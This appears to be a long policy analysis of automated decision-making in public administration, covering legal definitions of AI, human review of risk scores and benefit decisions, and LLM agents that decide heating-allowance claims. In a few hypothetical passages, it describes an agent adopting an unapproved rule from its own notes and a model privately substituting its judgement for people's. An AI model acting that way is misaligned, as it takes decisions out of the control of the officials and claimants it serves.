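Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer a different reason in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be liable to be judged. A juror can imagine being on trial and could one day be a defendant, which no program could be. The argument suits juries best. A well-paid official who refuses someone a disability benefit may be unlikely ever to need it, but could still fall ill, and knowing that may make some officials more careful.

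Both arguments are strongest where a decision carries blame, and they explain little about decisions on school buses. Neither justifies treating written rules differently from learned models, because a committee's points table can't condemn anyone or stand trial any more than a learned model can. Someone persuaded by these arguments should prefer Virginia's law, which reserves sentencing to people regardless of the type of software, to a law that exempts written rules.

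These arguments have also become more important. Huq thought that machines could not make decisions with an ethical element for the foreseeable future, so he could leave the hardest trials to people on technical grounds. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a later commentary on his article, notes that the technology has changed dramatically since 2020. Anyone who wants to keep such decisions for people now needs a reason that would hold even if machines were very capable.

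### Rules that nobody wrote

A learned model doesn't have to be a formula or a network. Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues developed a program called CORELS that learns a short list of if-then rules. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2018), they tried it on criminal records from Broward County, Florida. It produced this list for predicting whether someone would be arrested again within two years:

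1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list was about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data. CORELS finds such a list by looking for the lowest value of

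$$\frac{\text{errors}}{n} + \lambda K$$

where *n* is the number of past cases, *K* is the number of rules before the final "otherwise", and *λ* is a penalty for length that a person chooses. Suppose there are 10,000 cases and *λ* is 0.01. A list with three rules and 3,300 errors scores 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. A list with ten rules and 3,000 errors scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, so the program prefers the shorter one even though it makes more mistakes. It doesn't have to try every list, because it can prove that whole families of lists can't beat the best one found so far. When it stops, it has proved that no list built from the conditions it was given scores better.

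A defendant can follow these rules in a few seconds and see what is wrong with them, even though nobody wrote them. The first rule predicts that a 19-year-old man with no earlier offences will be arrested, based only on his age and sex, and his lawyer can challenge that in court.

Software built from hand-written rules can also be hard to follow. XCON, an expert system that the computer company Digital Equipment used to configure its machines, grew to around ten thousand hand-written rules, and even its engineers found it hard to predict how a new rule would affect the rest. A law intended to ensure that people can follow a system's rules therefore shouldn't judge this by whether people wrote them.

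### Matching the test to the purpose

Knowing what each requirement is for makes the disagreements in the table easier to understand. There are at least four possible purposes, and each depends on a different property.

If lawmakers care about **authority**, they should require that someone with the legal power adopt the rule, knowing what it does, before it applies to anyone. Finland's requirement that the authority draw up the rules serves this purpose. Human authorship is good evidence of such a choice but doesn't guarantee it, as the programmers in Colorado showed. A council that published a learned rule list, took comments and then voted for it would arguably have exercised more authority over its rule than Colorado did. The council would still need the legal power to adopt a rule with that content.

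A system fails on **stability** if its rule can change without anyone's approval. The French ban on self-revising algorithms targets this kind of change, and only the last of the five systems fails. A lawmaker concerned only with stability would have no reason to stop a locked network, let alone a scorecard.

**Explanation** requires that someone can work out which facts led to a person's result and tell that person in terms they could dispute. This is easy for the points table, the fitted scorecard and the rule list. It is usually hard for a large network, and might be hard for an expert system the size of XCON. Courts can test this property directly, as the EU's Court of Justice did when it told Dun & Bradstreet what an explanation must contain, so they don't need to classify the software first.

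The AI Act is the hardest of the five to match with a purpose, as its odd treatment of the two scorecards suggests. It would make more sense to apply the oversight duty to any program that decides who gets a loan or a benefit, however the program was made. The Act's narrower definition has a practical defense, since a law that covered every program with an if-statement might overwhelm regulators, but the list of high-risk uses already excludes most of those programs.

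**Individual attention** means that somebody can act on a relevant fact that the rule leaves out. None of the five systems provides it, and the hand-written table is no better than the network, so Article 22 is right to treat them all alike. But Huq points out that some laws deliberately make every fact outside the rule irrelevant. A driver who exceeds a limit of 50 miles an hour has broken it however carefully she drove, so a reviewer could check the speed camera but would have nothing to weigh. Under a duty to "drive reasonably", the reviewer would have to weigh how she drove. Finland's condition that nothing in the case requires individual consideration picks out cases like the speed limit, whether the software is rule-based or learned. An exemption for written rules doesn't pick them out, because even a rule as clear as Sundsvall's distance limit can have exceptions that call for judgement.

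## Designing human review and testing whether it works

A person who reviews software's decisions can make them better or worse. Suppose a benefits office's software decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. A caseworker reviews all 1,000 and corrects 40% of the errors, which leaves 30. But she also overturns 2% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 19 errors. The office ends up with 49 errors instead of 50, and at ten minutes a claim, the review takes about 167 hours.

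More generally, let *e* be the share of cases the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct results that she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

$$c\,e > w\,(1-e)$$

In the example, the left side is 0.020 and the right side is 0.019. Better software makes the condition harder to meet. If the software gets only 10 claims wrong, the same caseworker corrects 4 of them and adds about 20 new errors, leaving about 26 errors.

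This count gives every error equal weight. If the 20 corrected errors were wrongful refusals and the 19 new ones were small overpayments, the review may have been well worth 167 hours. The office can't know that unless it records the kind of each error its reviewer fixes or makes.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"), or do both. A provider of benefits software might build a screen showing which facts led to a refusal, and state in the instructions how long a proper review takes. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

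According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, the system must enable the people who oversee it, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such outputs (automation bias);
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
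- stop it safely.

A separate provision, Article 26, requires the deployer to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The provider has to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but it doesn't have to show that they over-rely on the output any less. A paragraph in the manual might be enough to meet this duty. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also criticise the Act for placing the duty mainly on the provider. The benefits office decides how many claims a caseworker must finish each week, and that may affect her reliance on the software more than anything in the manual.

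The article also doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it a continuing challenge to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guideline on implementing Article 14, but it refers to the Act's 2024 text, so it needs to be checked against the amended version.

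The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a watch list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. If each person spots 40% of false matches and they work independently, both miss 36% of them (0.6 × 0.6), so together they stop 64%. The gain shrinks if the second person can see the first person's decision.

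### Judges who received risk scores

Virginia's risk worksheet for nonviolent offenders, used statewide since July 2002, recommended the lowest-scoring quarter for an alternative to prison or jail, but judges could ignore the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the cut-off with otherwise very similar defendants just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the score influenced judges, even though fewer than half of the defendants recommended for an alternative got one.

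Stevenson and Doleac tested whether this helped by comparing eligible with ineligible defendants, before and after the change. Judges locked up the same share of eligible defendants as before, and there was no robust evidence that fewer of them reoffended. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

One reason was age. Young defendants got high scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. In the published version (2024), Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young. Whether the judges' departures were mistakes therefore depends on what sentencing is for,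 which an override rate can't show. Judges were also more often lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores, which is harder to defend.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives cleaner evidence. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court commissioners deciding on bail received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a random half of hearings. The PSA uses age and criminal history to score the risks of a new crime and of a missed court date from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. A second set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, commissioners released 45% without cash bail when they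 had the PSA and 58% when they didn't. But 28% of people in the PSA group and 27% in the other group were accused of new crimes, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The PSA didn't separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If they are right about bail, even a perfect judge using a perfect score could have prevented little crime.

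### Measuring mistakes that nobody can see

Bail decisions are hard to check because nobody learns whether a person who had to post bail would have stayed out of trouble without it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) present a way to evaluate such decisions in randomised trials despite this missing information.

Suppose each group in a trial has 1,000 people. Without the score, judges release 700 without bail, of whom 140 are rearrested and 560 are not. With the score, they release 680, of whom 130 are rearrested and 550 are not. Wrongful releases have fallen by 10. Because a coin toss formed the groups, both should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Judges released 10 fewer of them in the second group, so they must have required bail from 10 more of them. In general:

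$$\text{change in errors} = \text{change in bad releases} - \text{change in good releases}$$

Here that is −10 − (−10) = 0. The score changed who got bail without reducing the number of mistakes.

The researchers found much the same in interim data on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County. Judges disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 24.5% when they had, but seeing it didn't significantly reduce the rate of wrong decisions. Nor did it make them noticeably better at overriding the PSA in the right cases. Following the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judges imposed. In the version published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that a large language model would also have done worse than the judges, though that result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

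In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe a sister trial in Utah, covering 9,855 cases in which judges decided from paper files alone. In Dane County the PSA was usually harsher than the judge when they disagreed, but in Utah the judges were much harsher than the PSA. The Utah judges required cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in 52.7% of all cases when they couldn't see the PSA and 46.1% when they could. A developer who tested the review in one place would have learnt little about the other. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates judges and finds that their biases change the effect that a trial like Dane County's would measure.

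Blame may also affect how people use recommendations. The economist Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%, perhaps because judges who followed it were safer from criticism if the release went wrong. A caseworker who has to defend every override but never an agreement has a similar reason to agree.

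### Recruiters, lenders and doctors

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals stop software from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. Each person chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. A third had no AI. Another third got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate.

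Participants given the generic model followed it as readily as the others followed the fair one. Without AI, participants slightly favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic one led them to discriminate against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model didn't remove participants' own bias by nationality.

Participants often went against the model, choosing the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time even when the gap was fairly large. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, therefore uses the term "algorithm aversion" instead of automation bias. People can ignore much of a model's advice and still adopt some of its biases, so a high override rate is poor evidence that review works.

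Participants in the experiment earned money for picking applicants who performed well on a task, not for avoiding discrimination, which may partly explain the result. Many employers offer the same incentive, though, and some participants said in interviews that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

Studies of people who review the output of language models are fewer and smaller. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice. All of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered checking its output. The trial had no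 untrained group, so it is unknown whether the course helped, but it didn't stop the errors from lowering doctors' scores.

Researchers at the University of Washington gave people simulated AI advice on which job candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates in each round had equal credentials, and details such as names signalled their race. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people's choices shifted towards whichever group the advice favoured. The researchers controlled how biased the advice was, which makes its effect easier to measure, but the experiment doesn't show how often real systems give biased advice.

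### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green, whose survey of 41 oversight policies came up at the start, draws a harsher conclusion from such evidence. In his 2022 article, he argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies then do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed tool by saying that an official has the last word, and the agency and the vendor can blame that official if something goes wrong. *Loomis* fits his argument well, since the court allowed a secret score in sentencing because judges would see written warnings and keep their discretion.

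Green would require an agency to show, before adopting a tool, that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it plans. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval.

People do sometimes catch errors. At a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused the software to show staff some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Staff had other information about the family, so they could notice when a score made no sense. A reviewer who has only the software's input data lacks that advantage.

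Another reply is that removing the person can make decisions worse. In Dane County, following the PSA alone would have meant requiring bail from more people who didn't need it. Institutions also fail, as they did when they ignored legal warnings about Robodebt.

These replies limit Green's argument more than they refute it. He wants agencies to stop relying on human review without evidence that it works, but he doesn't want to abolish it. The Dane County trial shows that a court can get such evidence, but it took years and a Harvard research team, and a benefits office needs a method that takes less time and fewer researchers.

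### Choosing the cases

Before designing or testing human review, the office has to write down what a correct decision is and when a caseworker should override the software. This might take a lawyer and two experienced caseworkers a week. They can test what they wrote by separately deciding the same 50 old claims. If they disagree on 15, the problem lies in the rules or the guidance, and the office can't measure reviewers against them yet.

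The office can then decide which claims need most attention. Suppose it can pick out 200 of the 1,000 claims, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. It might choose claims where the software's result is uncertain, the applicant has written a comment or the facts are unusual. The same caseworker corrects 12 of the 30 errors and wrongly overturns about 3 (2%) of the 170 correct results. The total number of errors falls from 50 to about 41, and the review takes 33 hours instead of 167.

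But nobody then looks at the other 800 claims, which contain 20 errors, so the office should also send a random sample of them to a person, as Texas does with exam answers. If errors are as common in that sample as in the selected claims, the selection isn't working. The office can't skip the 800 if the law requires real human involvement in every decision, as the British test does for organisations that want to avoid making solely automated ones. It can still spend thirty minutes on each difficult claim and five on each simple one.

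### Deciding before seeing the output

Where possible, the caseworker should record her own decision before the software shows its result. If she sees the result first, it may draw her attention to the facts that support it.

Suppose a reviewer changes her mind on 30 claims after seeing the software's output, and a senior colleague finds that 12 of the changes corrected a mistake and 18 introduced one. The software's advice is then making her decisions worse, even if it is usually correct on easy claims. If the numbers are reversed, the advice helps, and the office should worry about the claims on which she kept her first answer.

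The method is slow because the reviewer has to work through the file without help, so the office may want to use it only for serious or difficult claims. It also doesn't suit every task. A reviewer checking a letter drafted by a language model can't judge the letter before seeing it, but she can first list the facts and reasons it should contain. The method has failed if she enters a token answer and then always adopts the software's. Timestamps will usually reveal this, for example by showing that she entered her first decision after four seconds.

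### Planting cases with known answers

Airport security staff search X-ray images for weapons that are almost never there, so the software at many airports adds pictures of fictitious weapons to the images of real bags and records whether staff notice. A benefits office can test its reviewers in a similar way, using invented claims or old ones whose correct result it knows. It should show some of these claims with a wrong software result and others with a correct one, because a reviewer who overturned everything would catch every planted error.

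Reviewing fifty planted errors takes about eight hours, and writing believable files takes additional time. If a caseworker catches 20 of the 50, her true detection rate is probably between 26% and 54%. That range is narrow enough to tell a good review from a useless one, but too wide to rank two caseworkers who caught 20 and 23. The office must also make sure that no planted claim leads to a payment or a letter.

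Staff may learn to recognise the planted files, for instance because the invented applicants never have a messy work history. If they do, the office would notice that staff catch far more planted errors than real ones. Staff may also become more alert if errors are much more common in the test than in ordinary work, so the planted errors should be spread thinly over several months.

### Counting right and wrong overrides

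In the original example, the caseworker's decisions look like this:

| | Software was right | Software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She kept the result | 931 | 30 |
| She overturned it | 19 | 20 |

An office that records only the override rate, 3.9%, learns almost nothing from it, because the rate would be the same whether all 39 overrides were right or all were wrong. To find out which were right, the office can have a second person decide those 39 claims again without knowing what the software or the caseworker decided. At ten minutes each, this takes six and a half hours.

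The second person should also decide a random sample of the claims on which the caseworker agreed with the software. A sample of 200 would contain about six errors that she missed, which gives a rough estimate of the 30 in the full set. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend auditing overrides for bias and monitoring the final outcomes. The sample also matters because, if the office questions only overrides, its staff will soon learn that agreeing with the software is safer.

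The office should break the counts down by direction of error and by applicant group. If a caseworker corrects wrongful refusals only for applicants who write fluent letters, the total may improve while other applicants are treated unfairly. With 39 overrides per 1,000 claims, this pattern may take a year to detect, and a small office may never have enough cases to be sure.

If the table still shows 49 errors after the office has tried better guidance, more time and a different choice of claims, repairing the software will do more good. Lowering the software's error rate from 5% to 4% would prevent ten errors in every 1,000 claims, ten times as many as the review did. The law may still require the review, and applicants may still need someone who can listen to them, but the office should stop citing the review as the reason a faulty program is safe to use.

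## Applying the distinctions to advanced AI

Suppose a municipality pays a heating allowance to households with an income below €1,500 a month, and may pay it to others in special circumstances. It could use a large language model in at least three ways:

1. The model reads the policy and a claim, and decides the claim.
2. The model turns the policy into ordinary code, which an official checks and adopts. The code then decides claims without the model.
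3. The model works as an agent, which means that it chooses and carries out its own steps. It calls other software along the way, such as a calculator with written rules and a learned model that reads payslips, and then decides the claim.

| Case | Did people write the rule that decides? | Can the system change its own rule? | Can it weigh special circumstances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model applies the policy | Only the policy, not the way the model applies it | No, if the municipality fixes the version | Yes, but the law may reserve this for an official |
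| Official adopts drafted code | Arguably, if the official understood it | No | No |
| Agent with tools | In part | Yes, if it keeps notes between claims | Yes, with the same limit |

### A model that applies a written policy

In the first system, a network whose weights came from data produces the decision from the policy and the claim, though the municipality might call the system rule-based because people wrote the €1,500 limit. If a programmer raised the limit to €1,600 in ordinary code, every household between the two limits would get the allowance. Those households would almost certainly get it too if an official made the same change in the model's instructions, but only because the model has learned to follow instructions.

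The EU's AI Act clearly covers this system. Its preamble excludes only rules "defined solely" by people, and the European Commission gives language models that learn to predict the next piece of a sentence as an example of machine learning. Finland is a closer case, because section 53e requires the software to be steered by processing rules that a person wrote in advance, and written instructions to a language model fit those words rather well. The model would still not qualify, because the Finnish government reads the section as excluding techniques based on probabilities.

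The system handles unusual claims better than a calculator does. Suppose a claimant received €1,520 in March because her employer paid some overdue wages. A calculator would reject her claim. A language model can read her letter, see that she normally earns €1,400 and treat this as a special circumstance. That may well be the right decision, but Germany's section 35a bars software from making this kind of choice. A more capable model would choose better but would still lack the legal power to do so.

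### Code that a model drafts and an official adopts

In the second case, a language model helped to build the software that decides claims, but the software itself is an ordinary if-statement. It could still count as AI on a literal reading of the Commission's guidelines, because paragraph 46 exempts basic data processing only if it involves no learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle", and paragraph 10 includes the building phase in that lifecycle.

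A court would probably reject that reading, because it would make much new software count as AI now that programmers routinely use language models. A better test is whether the program derived its own way of getting from input to output. The €1,500 limit came from the policy, whereas the 2.8 km cut-off for the school bus came from past decisions.

This argument is weaker if the model adds a rule that isn't in the policy. Suppose the policy doesn't mention lodgers, and the draft code counts half of a lodger's rent as income. If the official notices this and has the power to decide the question, it becomes the municipality's rule. If she misses it, nobody with authority has chosen it, as happened when programmers in Colorado invented rules for benefit claims. She could ask the model to list every point the policy didn't cover, but the list may be incomplete, so she should also check for herself.

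The adopted code can't change itself. But if the municipality lets the model rewrite the code and put it into use whenever the policy changes, the model and the code together form a self-revising system, even though every version of the code consists of if-statements.

### An agent that calls fixed and learned tools

The agent's calculator always adds up correctly, but that doesn't make the agent's decisions rule-based. If the agent mistakes a yearly bonus for monthly pay, the calculator will correctly compare the wrong income with €1,500. The agent's decision about whether to call the calculator is also learned.

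Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems rules out splitting a system into harmless-looking modules. It expressly covers agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, so the Commission would assess the municipality's agent and its AI tools as one system. The payslip reader might be exempt on its own as a preparatory tool, but it loses the exemption here if the combined system influences key aspects of the decision on the allowance.

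The paragraph refers to "several AI systems", and the calculator isn't one. A supplier could argue that this keeps the calculator outside the paragraph's scope, but that would achieve little, because the agent is AI and produces the decision. Under paragraph 76, a procedural function can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed into outputs that materially influence the case. A tool that renames scanned files might qualify, but one that picks which payslips the agent sees would not.

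An agent can also fail the self-revision test without any change to its weights. Suppose it keeps notes from earlier claims, including the note "officials usually reject handwritten payslips". If it applies that note to later claims, it has adopted a rule that nobody approved. The French constitutional court's ban on self-revising algorithms refers to rules, not weights, so it would probably cover this agent if the agent decided claims alone.

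### Why locked weights don't guarantee stable behaviour

A language model with locked weights can decide the same claim differently on different days. One cause is sampling, the use of chance in choosing each word. Suppose the model has to choose between "grant" and "refuse", and its internal score for "grant" is higher by 1. The probability that it grants the claim is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/T}}$$

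where *T* is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model grants 73% of identical claims. At 0.4, the setting in Sundsvall's log, it grants 92%, so about eight in a hundred identical households would get a refusal by chance. At 0.1 it grants practically all of them. A low temperature makes the model more consistent but not more correct, since it would refuse just as reliably if "refuse" had the higher score.

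*AI-Powered Rules as Code* (Kennan, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Georgetown University with American benefit rules. When the researchers asked a model to pick out the rules in a policy manual, the results depended heavily on how they phrased the request. They also accidentally left a chatbot's memory setting on, so a few of its answers drew on earlier questions. A benefits office could easily do the same, and one family's claim might then affect the next family's.

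The documents and tools around the model can also change its answers. Kennan and colleagues supplied documents that did not include Georgia's rule on how long a food assistance approval lasts. The model got the rule wrong, apparently because it answered as if the rule were somewhere in them. An income register could cause a similar error if it switched from reporting net pay to gross pay without notice.

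An authority that wants a stable system should therefore fix and record the whole configuration: weights, instructions, temperature, memory, documents and the version of every tool.

### A written specification is guidance for the model

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. It reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover.

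A sentence in the Model Spec affects the model mainly through training, which makes the intended behaviour more likely. A computer, by contrast, executes "if income is below 1,500, grant" every time it reaches that line, so such a document should not be treated as the model's program. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the revision, calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and says it is mainly for human readers. For unclear situations, the Model Spec offers lists of considerations instead of a mechanical rule. For example, an agent should prefer reversible actions and keep them in proportion to its task.

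OpenAI also explains why its models don't always follow the Model Spec. Training may lag behind the text, can accidentally teach contrary behaviour, and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then act differently in a new situation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company still admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the revised version. To measure compliance, OpenAI has another model grade the answers. It found that this grader, which in principle should need only the Model Spec, was more accurate when given an added note on what counts as compliance in each test.

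A supplier can't make a learned model rule-based by publishing rules for it. If a municipality has to be certain that its agent never deletes a claim, it should deny the agent permission to delete claims, a restriction that ordinary software can enforce.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes a passage from the revised text that bears on discretion. According to the passage, a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, but one that "privately decides" what people really want replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI says the model should raise such considerations and leave the decision to the person. That suits a model advising an official about the claimant with the overdue wages. It doesn't settle what the model should do when no official is available, so the municipality has to specify in advance whether such claims wait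 for one.

The supplier can also change the guidance. Mowshowitz notes that the October revision moved the principle on controlling side effects from a level nobody can override to one users can override. The change may make little practical difference, but an office that relied on the old version would want to know about it.

### Experiments with turning benefit law into code

Experiments by Kennan and colleagues give some idea of what an official should look for in drafted code. The experiments covered the rules for SNAP food assistance and Medicaid in seven states and mostly used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

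In one experiment, researchers gave the model the official policy manuals and asked 19 questions about each of 12 state programmes. Two people scored the 228 answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy and completeness. Programme averages were between 4.2 and 5 for accuracy, but only between 1.7 and 3.2 for completeness. The typical answer was accurate but left out conditions that could change the result. In the worst answer, the model was asked who qualifies for SNAP in Georgia and wrongly listed an age range of 53 to 59 and voluntary enrolment in a work programme.

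In another experiment, the model had to fill in a template of rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas, which the researchers had written by hand. Without the manuals, it got none of the income and asset limits right. When it could search the manuals, it got all but one category fully right in each state. But people had already done part of the work by deciding which rules the template should contain.

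The last experiment is closest to the municipality's second option. The model had to write a program that determines who must register for work to receive SNAP in Georgia. The researchers judged the results by inspection, so there is no error rate.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Short request with the policy text | Ran unreliably and gave wrong answers |
| Detailed request with the policy text | Ran better and was partly correct |
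| Summary first, then an outline, then code | Did not run |

The short request produced a program that needed the applicant's school status but never collected it, so it stopped with an error. That mistake is annoying but harmless, because somebody will notice it. The third method led to a more worrying mistake, because a program containing it could run for years unnoticed. The outline exempted everyone who cares for another person, although the policy exempts only those who care for a young child or someone incapacitated.

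The third method did badly because errors in each step carried over to the next. If each step preserves 95% of the rules, about 86% (0.95³) are still right after three steps, so a policy with 40 rules ends up with five or six wrong ones.

Models have become far better at programming since 2024, so these figures are not a sound basis for estimating how often a current model would fail. Kennan and colleagues recommend repeating the tests with newer models. One of their difficulties was that they had no set of test cases written by policy experts. A municipality would need such a set however good the model was, because otherwise it couldn't tell a correct program from one that merely ran.

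### What a machine-checked proof can establish

A test covers only the cases somebody tries, whereas a formal proof can cover all of them. Even a ten-byte input has about 10²⁴ possible values, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 38 million years to try them all.

Until recently such proofs took experts years. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's model Claude has now proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the firm Theorem, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A proof checker, which is a program with fixed rules, can verify each step, so nobody has to read the proofs or trust Claude.

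According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. They show that, within a mathematical model of a certain processor and operating system, these programs end normally on any input under 64 MB, without crashing or misusing memory. This is valuable for security, but it doesn't show that a program makes correct decisions, since a program that refuses every claim for a heating allowance can also run without crashing.

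The municipality could ask for a proof of something closer to its policy:

$$\text{for every claim } c:\quad \text{grant}(c) \iff \text{income}(c) < 1500$$

If the code passes, it will treat every possible income as this line requires. But the line, which somebody had to write, leaves out special circumstances, so a valid proof would not rule out unlawful refusals of people who have them.

The same goes for Robodebt. A perfect proof that the code averaged incomes as specified would have left every false debt in place.

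Proof would have helped if somebody had instead specified that people who reported their income correctly owe nothing, because the attempt to prove it would have failed. So lawyers and caseworkers should write down what must never happen, then use the model and the proof checker to search for a case where it does. "Special circumstances" can't be written as a formula, but the municipality could still prove that its program never refuses a claim with a letter attached before a person has read the letter.

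### Let the model propose and checked code decide

One sensible design for the allowance is to have a language model read the payslips and enter the income, since rule-based software is weakest at reading documents. Code that officials have checked then applies the income limit. This lets the municipality publish the rule, prove that the code follows it and trace any refusal to a figure.

The main objection, as in the SCHUFA case, is that whatever supplies the input may in effect make the decision. If the model enters €1,520 instead of €1,420, the code will always refuse the claim. The whole system would also still be AI under the Act.

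The objection is serious but manageable for facts that the claimant knows, such as her income and rent, because the municipality can show her the figures and let her correct them before the code runs. This works much less well if the model's "fact" is itself a judgement, such as whether a household is "vulnerable", because the checked code would then contribute little to the decision.

### Require human approval of rule changes

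A second safeguard is to have an official approve every change to a rule before it affects anyone. For a language model, the official must approve changes to the instructions, stored notes and tools as well as the weights. Approval keeps the legal power with the authority and gives the claimant a named person who chose the rule.

But the official may be less capable than the system. If a model rewrites 10,000 lines of benefit code overnight and analyzes how they interact better than anyone in the office could, requiring her signature may only add delay. Experiments on human review give little reason to expect her to catch a subtle error just because she is required to check for one.

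The official doesn't always need to match the model's ability, though, because checking can be much easier than producing. A proof checker is far simpler than the model that finds the proof. Similarly, an official who couldn't have written the new code can still judge the past claims that the code would decide differently. This doesn't work when she can't judge the results either, for example if the change concerns a medical question that few specialists understand. A second model could explain the change to her, but it may miss the same problems as the first. In such a field the authority should make smaller changes or get outside evidence on outcomes, and admit that her approval mainly settles who is responsible.

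### Reserve discretionary cases for people

The municipality could let software decide claims that depend only on income and send claims involving special circumstances to an official. This arrangement fits laws such as Germany's section 35a, and it gives the claimant with the overdue wages somebody who can act on her letter.

But something has to sort the claims. If the model classifies a letter as containing nothing special, it has already made the judgment that the law left to the official, and she will never see the claim. A model that sorts 99% of claims with letters correctly would still misroute 20 out of 2,000.

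A simple written rule is safer here than a sophisticated learned one. Finland's employment offices send any reply in a jobseeker's own words to a person. The municipality could do the same with every letter, and let the model refer additional claims to the official but never remove any. The official would read many letters that change nothing, and claimants might wait longer. If the wait reached several months, reserving these cases for people could do more harm than letting the model grant the obvious claims and send only possible refusals to the official.

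### Widen autonomy in stages

The last option is to give the system more freedom as its results justify it, as Utah is doing with AI prescriptions. The model might first only advise, then grant claims alone, and later refuse some. This is better than permanently fixing the human role based on what models could do in 2024.

The main objection is that a good record under supervision may not predict what happens without it, partly because rare errors need very large samples. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives approximately

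$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 claims without an error, the municipality can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that serious errors affect fewer than one claim in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 claims without one. Both estimates assume that errors are independent and the system stays the same, but one bad update can affect everybody at once.

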